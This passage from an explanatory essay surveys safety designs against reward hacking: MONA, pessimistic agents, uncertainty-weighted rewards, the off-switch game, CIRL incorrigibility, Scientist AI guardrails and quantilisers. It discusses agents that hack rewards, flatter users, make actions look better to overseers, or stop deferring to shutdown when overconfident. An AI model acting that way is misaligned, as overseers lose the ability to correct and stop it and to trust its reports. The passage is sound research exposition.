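MONA gives up strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. A human overseer would probably not have approved AlphaGo's move 37, for example. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think the risks it addresses are still limited. MONA also doesn't address single-step hacks. A chatbot can still flatter the user, and an agent still has an incentive to make its present action look better to the overseer than it is. Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good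 behaviour, since a model may have picked up another motive elsewhere in training. An overseer who approved of harmful steps would get a harmful agent, so the approval has to be desirable even if the outcome reward isn't.

### Treating uncertain rewards with caution

An agent could also be more careful where its reward is more likely to be wrong. Suppose three reward models score a bold plan at 10, 10 and −5, and a familiar plan at 3, 3 and 2. The bold plan has the higher average, 5 against about 2.7, but an agent that judges each plan by its lowest score chooses the familiar one. If the −5 was a mistake and the bold plan is really worth 10, the designers lose at least 7 points through this caution.

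Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter developed a theory of such agents in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent keeps many hypotheses about how the world and its rewards work. It selects the most probable ones, adding more until their combined probability passes a set level, and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. When no plan looks good enough, it hands the decision to a mentor, such as a person. Under an assumption about its hypotheses, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. It eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor.

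The guarantee covers disasters that nobody thought to list, which is an advantage over patching a reward. But it also covers unprecedented benefits, such as the first cure for a disease. The agent is an idealisation that no computer could run exactly, and Cohen told Hear This Idea that he was finding it tricky to make pessimistic reinforcement learning work in practice.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes a more practical version. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value and also records how much human judges disagree about its reward. The more the estimates vary or the judges disagree, the less weight the reward gets in training. This discount is separate from γ, which discounts rewards for delay.

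Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking in gridworlds than with other methods, and good results on simulated robots. The judges were simulated too, so we don't know how well the method works when real people disagree. Singha also proves that the value estimates converge to a single answer, but that doesn't show that the answer is good.

The method assumes that the reward's errors are small wherever uncertainty is low. This assumption would have failed in CoastRunners, where every estimate could have agreed on the points for targets in the lagoon, as could every judge who had thought only about normal racing. Scaling uncertain rewards towards zero can also make a dangerous action more attractive, since a penalty of −10 might become −2. A pessimistic agent would keep the penalty at −10.

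### Agents that let people decide

Uncertainty can also give an agent a reason to let people stop it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). An agent can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. It doesn't know the plan's value U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows U and chooses sensibly, then

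E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the best the agent can do alone. Suppose the agent thinks the plan has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 30 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting alone is worth 7 − 6 = 1. Letting the person decide is worth 7, because the person will block the plan if it is bad.

People make mistakes, however. If the person chooses wrongly 20 percent of the time, asking is worth 5.6 − 1.2 = 4.4, still more than acting alone. But if the agent becomes 99 percent sure that the plan is good, acting alone is worth 9.7 and asking only about 7.9, so the agent stops asking. This is fine if its confidence is justified, but otherwise the agent will ignore people when they most need to stop it.

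*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives examples in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The agent starts out uncertain about the reward function, but its prior beliefs must still give some weight to what people really want. Designers could instead require the agent to obey the command whatever it believes. This makes stopping more reliable, but the agent's usefulness then depends on people noticing problems in time.

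### Prediction without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further and propose building powerful AI that isn't an agent. Their *Scientist AI* is designed to explain and predict, and has no goal of changing the world. It has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities that account for uncertainty about the theories.

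Besides helping with research, such a system could act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. This could work even if the agent's reward were flawed, as long as the estimates were accurate and the threshold strict enough. A limit of 1 percent per action would be too loose for an agent that takes many actions. If it took 1,000 actions with a 0.5 percent risk each, we should expect about five of them to cause serious harm.

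A system trained to predict may still have a goal. Cohen points out in his interview that supervised learning, in which a program learns to give correct labels, can be described as extremely short-sighted reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct prediction. The short horizon matters because a predictor whose reward depended on later accuracy could gain by making the world easier to predict. Designers therefore have to train predictors to answer correctly without rewarding them for the effects of their answers.

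People can also turn a good predictor into an agent. If someone repeatedly asks which action would earn the most money and then carries out the answer, the person and the predictor together form a profit maximiser, whose goal may be undesirable. Without this loop, people have to decide and act for themselves, which is slower. Under the proposal, the predictor doesn't need a desirable goal, but the proposal still depends on honest probabilities, a sound definition of harm, and users who ask for good things.

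### Is a modest standard easier to meet?

Each of these designs depends on another source for its benefit. The penalties and quantilisers rely on a trusted policy, MONA on an approver, and the cautious and deferential agents on a prior that gives substantial weight to what people actually want. One could conclude that the designs only move the problem of specifying a desirable goal somewhere else.

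Methods that limit optimisation need much less than a complete reward function. A reward that an agent will maximise has to score strategies correctly, including ones nobody has seen, whereas a trusted policy only has to do harm rarely, which people can check by watching it. If 3,000 independent trials produce no harmful action, we can be about 95 percent confident that the rate of harmful trials is below 0.1 percent. Approving actions is also easier than specifying a complete reward. For example, a nurse who couldn't write down everything that makes medical care good can still refuse to give a fatal dose.

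This reply seems right for a limited kind of benefit. The quantiliser's guarantee doesn't weaken as the agent gets better at finding high proxy rewards, because no ranking of the trusted policy's actions can break the bound. It also holds whatever goal the agent has learned, provided that the agent's behaviour stays within the bound. A change of circumstances is a bigger problem. If people tested a driving policy only in summer, its good record is little evidence of how the policy, or a quantiliser based on it, will behave on ice.

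The modest standard also becomes harder to meet when people want better results. To keep the risk of harm per action below 0.1 percent with q = 0.01, the trusted policy's own risk must be below 0.001 percent, which would take about 300,000 harmless trials to establish. If only one in a billion of the plans that human scientists might propose would cure a disease, a quantiliser would need a q of about one in a billion to choose such a plan reliably. Even a trusted policy with a one in a million risk of disaster would then give no useful guarantee. Selecting in stages doesn't help by itself, since taking the best tenth three times has the same effect as taking the best thousandth once. People would have to remove harmful plans between the stages, which would require recognising the harm in plans that no human had made before.
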